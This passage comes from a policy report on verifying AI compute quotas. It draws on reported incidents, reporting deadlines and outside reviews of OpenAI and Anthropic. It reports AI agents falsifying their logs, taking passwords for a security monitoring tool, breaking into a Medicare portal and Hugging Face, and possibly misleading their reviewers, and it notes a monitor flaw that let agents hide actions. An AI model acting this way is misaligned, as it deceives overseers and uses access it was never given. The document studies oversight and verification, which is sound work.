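A company may also know the facts and decide that they don't need to be disclosed. OpenAI said it had not disclosed the German wiki episode because it was not a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already reported. In the Medicare case, it said the delay between discovery and notice was due to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. Some checking is reasonable, because a mistaken report would waste everyone's time, but four weeks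 is a long time for it.

A developer is unlikely to overlook an entire restricted run, since even the smallest one in the example occupies 100,000 chips for 69 hours. It could more easily lose track of the total compute when work is divided into smaller runs. A thousand experiments of 10^22 FLOP each, all searching for good settings for the same model, add up to 10^25 FLOP, yet each takes only seven hours on 1,000 chips. If a dozen teams run them, nobody might add up the total. An honest developer could also miss something that happened during a declared run, such as an agent copying data to an outside server.

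Records may be wrong even if no person has changed them. During the Hugging Face incident, agents worked out how to make their logs show a different command from the one they had run. They had done this in about 7% of the transcripts that outside reviewers examined, though only in small experiments. On 19 July other agents obtained passwords belonging to OpenAI's security monitoring tool. If a quota permits tests of models that can do this, the host state's logs are weak evidence even when that state is honest. The network taps and early commitments described in the section on computing experiments would help, provided the agents can't reach the devices.

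### What the delays imply for a reporting schedule

Under each law, the reporting deadline runs from when the developer learns of an incident. If OpenAI discovered the Medicare breach on 12 August and the laws covered it, the deadlines would be as follows.

| Deadline | Latest date for a report | Days after the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 72 hours, as in New York | 15 August | 57 |
| 5 days, for serious cybersecurity breaches under the EU's voluntary code of practice | 17 August | 59 |
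| 15 days, as in California | 27 August | 69 |
| What OpenAI did | 10 September | 83 |

The strictest deadline would have saved 26 days and still left a gap of eight weeks. Most of the delay came before discovery, so a quota agreement would need to say how often the host state must search its records, as well as how quickly it must report what it finds. If the search works,

longest delay = time between searches + time to search + reporting deadline

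A monthly search that takes a week, followed by a 15-day deadline, allows a delay of over seven weeks. A daily search that takes six hours, followed by a 24-hour deadline, allows a delay of 54 hours, which is just short enough to report a problem before a 69-hour run finishes.

OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, published on 16 September, is a voluntary policy for disclosing cases in which models act against their instructions. OpenAI aims to publish straightforward cases within six business days and those needing a minor investigation within twelve, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*. Complex cases have no fixed timetable. OpenAI says the Hugging Face incident would have been one of these, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026). Tom's Hardware reports that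 cases affecting a third party are also treated this way, with an initial notice "as soon as possible". The most serious incidents therefore have no deadline. A quota should instead require a one-paragraph notice of a serious problem within a day and allow more time for the full explanation.

The reporting calendar built earlier from treaty precedents would also need to change. It requires a completion report within 30 days of the end of each run. If the agent that entered the Medicare portal had been part of a restricted run ending on 19 June, the report would have been due on 19 July, more than three weeks before OpenAI is known to have noticed anything. The host state would have filed a false report in good faith. Host states therefore need a way to correct reports without penalty, or they will have a reason not to look for mistakes. To keep a cheater from using the same excuse, the parties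 could accept only corrections that arrive before the other side raises the matter.

The recipient also has to read reports promptly. OpenAI's email to the Australian agency went to a public inbox that staff checked once a day, and they saw it almost 36 hours after it arrived. They confirmed the weakness and took the portal offline on 15 September, five days after the email. The prime minister's office heard four days after that. An inspecting state could lose a week this way through no fault of the host, so the parties have good reason to name duty officers on both sides and regularly test the communication line between them.

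In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI identified its agents partly because Hugging Face had kept its own records, which included the name of an OpenAI server. The inspecting state could similarly check a developer's declaration against the records of its electricity supplier, network provider or the company that rents it chips.

### What reviewers got after the Hugging Face attack

OpenAI invited two non-profit organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to examine what its agents had done. Their report, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), discloses more than usual about the terms of the review. Three people spent six days on OpenAI's premises between 29 July and 16 August. They questioned nine researchers and received about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' written reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files the agents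 had exchanged. OpenAI chose the period they could investigate, 26 June to 13 July, and could remove any non-public information from the published text, apart from the general terms of the review.

METR had set out beforehand what a full investigation of this kind would require. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists the main requirements, which can be compared with what METR had.

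| Access METR wants | Access it had |
|---|---|
| Running all the models involved | It could use GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the research model behind most of the attack |
| Complete transcripts, or the means to reconstruct events | About 1,300 transcripts, most with small parts missing |
| Interviews with staff | Nine researchers |
| Searching the training data for similar behaviour | Outside the agreed scope |

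The review also left out three things an inspecting state would want to know: how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far the break-in had spread, and whether the company's own investigation was sound.

OpenAI picked the first set of about 285 transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion. After METR pointed out that this set might be incomplete, OpenAI supplied a broader one. METR then drew 100 messages at random from the agents' message board and looked for the transcript in which an agent had written each one. It concluded that the agents in its set had produced well over 95% of the relevant messages. This was a small check, but an inspecting state could use the same sampling method to test whether a declared list of runs is complete. The method works only if the records sampled for the check are reliable, and here OpenAI had supplied both those records and the transcripts.

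Nobody could read all the material in six days, since many transcripts ran to millions of tokens. The reviewers had AI agents do much of the reading, using about $400,000 worth of free computing from OpenAI. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had carried out the attack. METR found a number of errors in the agents' work and could not rule out that the agents had misled it on purpose. Inspectors from a rival state would presumably refuse to rely on the host's model, but with the same amount of text to read, they would have to bring their own model into the secure room.

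METR also acknowledges considering how its report might affect other companies' willingness to invite reviewers, but it stands by its conclusions. Inspectors with a treaty right to enter would have less reason to worry about being invited back.

### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to place outside evaluators within the company, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to do the same. Anthropic had partly fulfilled its pledge by mid-October. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees had company computers, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic cannot veto their findings but can require narrow deletions, which METR may dispute in public without revealing the deleted text.

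Its other evaluators have less. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is reviewing one chapter of a risk report and needs approval to publish. The work of Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture, is at an early stage. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that Accenture and Anthropic already had a commercial partnership, and that a group of evaluators had opposed such ties in an open letter.

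OpenAI had tried the idea before the pledge, when one researcher from METR and one from Redwood studied its system for monitoring agents between 21 July and 11 August. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that they found several weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions. These findings bear on OpenAI's claim that its current monitoring would have raised an alarm more than a day before the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI says it has fixed the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the researchers have not verified the fixes. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary that did not indicate what OpenAI had removed.

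In October OpenAI was still completing contracts with permanent evaluators, according to Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), a repost of a CNBC report. The company had also just dismissed three employees, two of whom believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this and says they broke its rules on sensitive information. One of the two says former colleagues are now afraid to speak to third parties. Such fear would weaken the interviews inspectors need to judge a run's purpose.

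Embedded evaluators study whether a company's models and practices are dangerous. Nobody has asked them to count training runs, and they would need different access to do so. Anthropic doesn't share model architecture or customer data with METR. Without the architecture, an evaluator may not learn the number of weights, which is one of the two inputs needed to calculate a run's size. Without customer data, it is harder to confirm that chips not used for the counted runs were serving customers. Since Anthropic withholds this information from a friendly non-profit in its own country, an American or Chinese company would be unlikely to volunteer it to the other government's inspectors. The agreement would have to compel access, with managed access to protect information the inspectors don't need.
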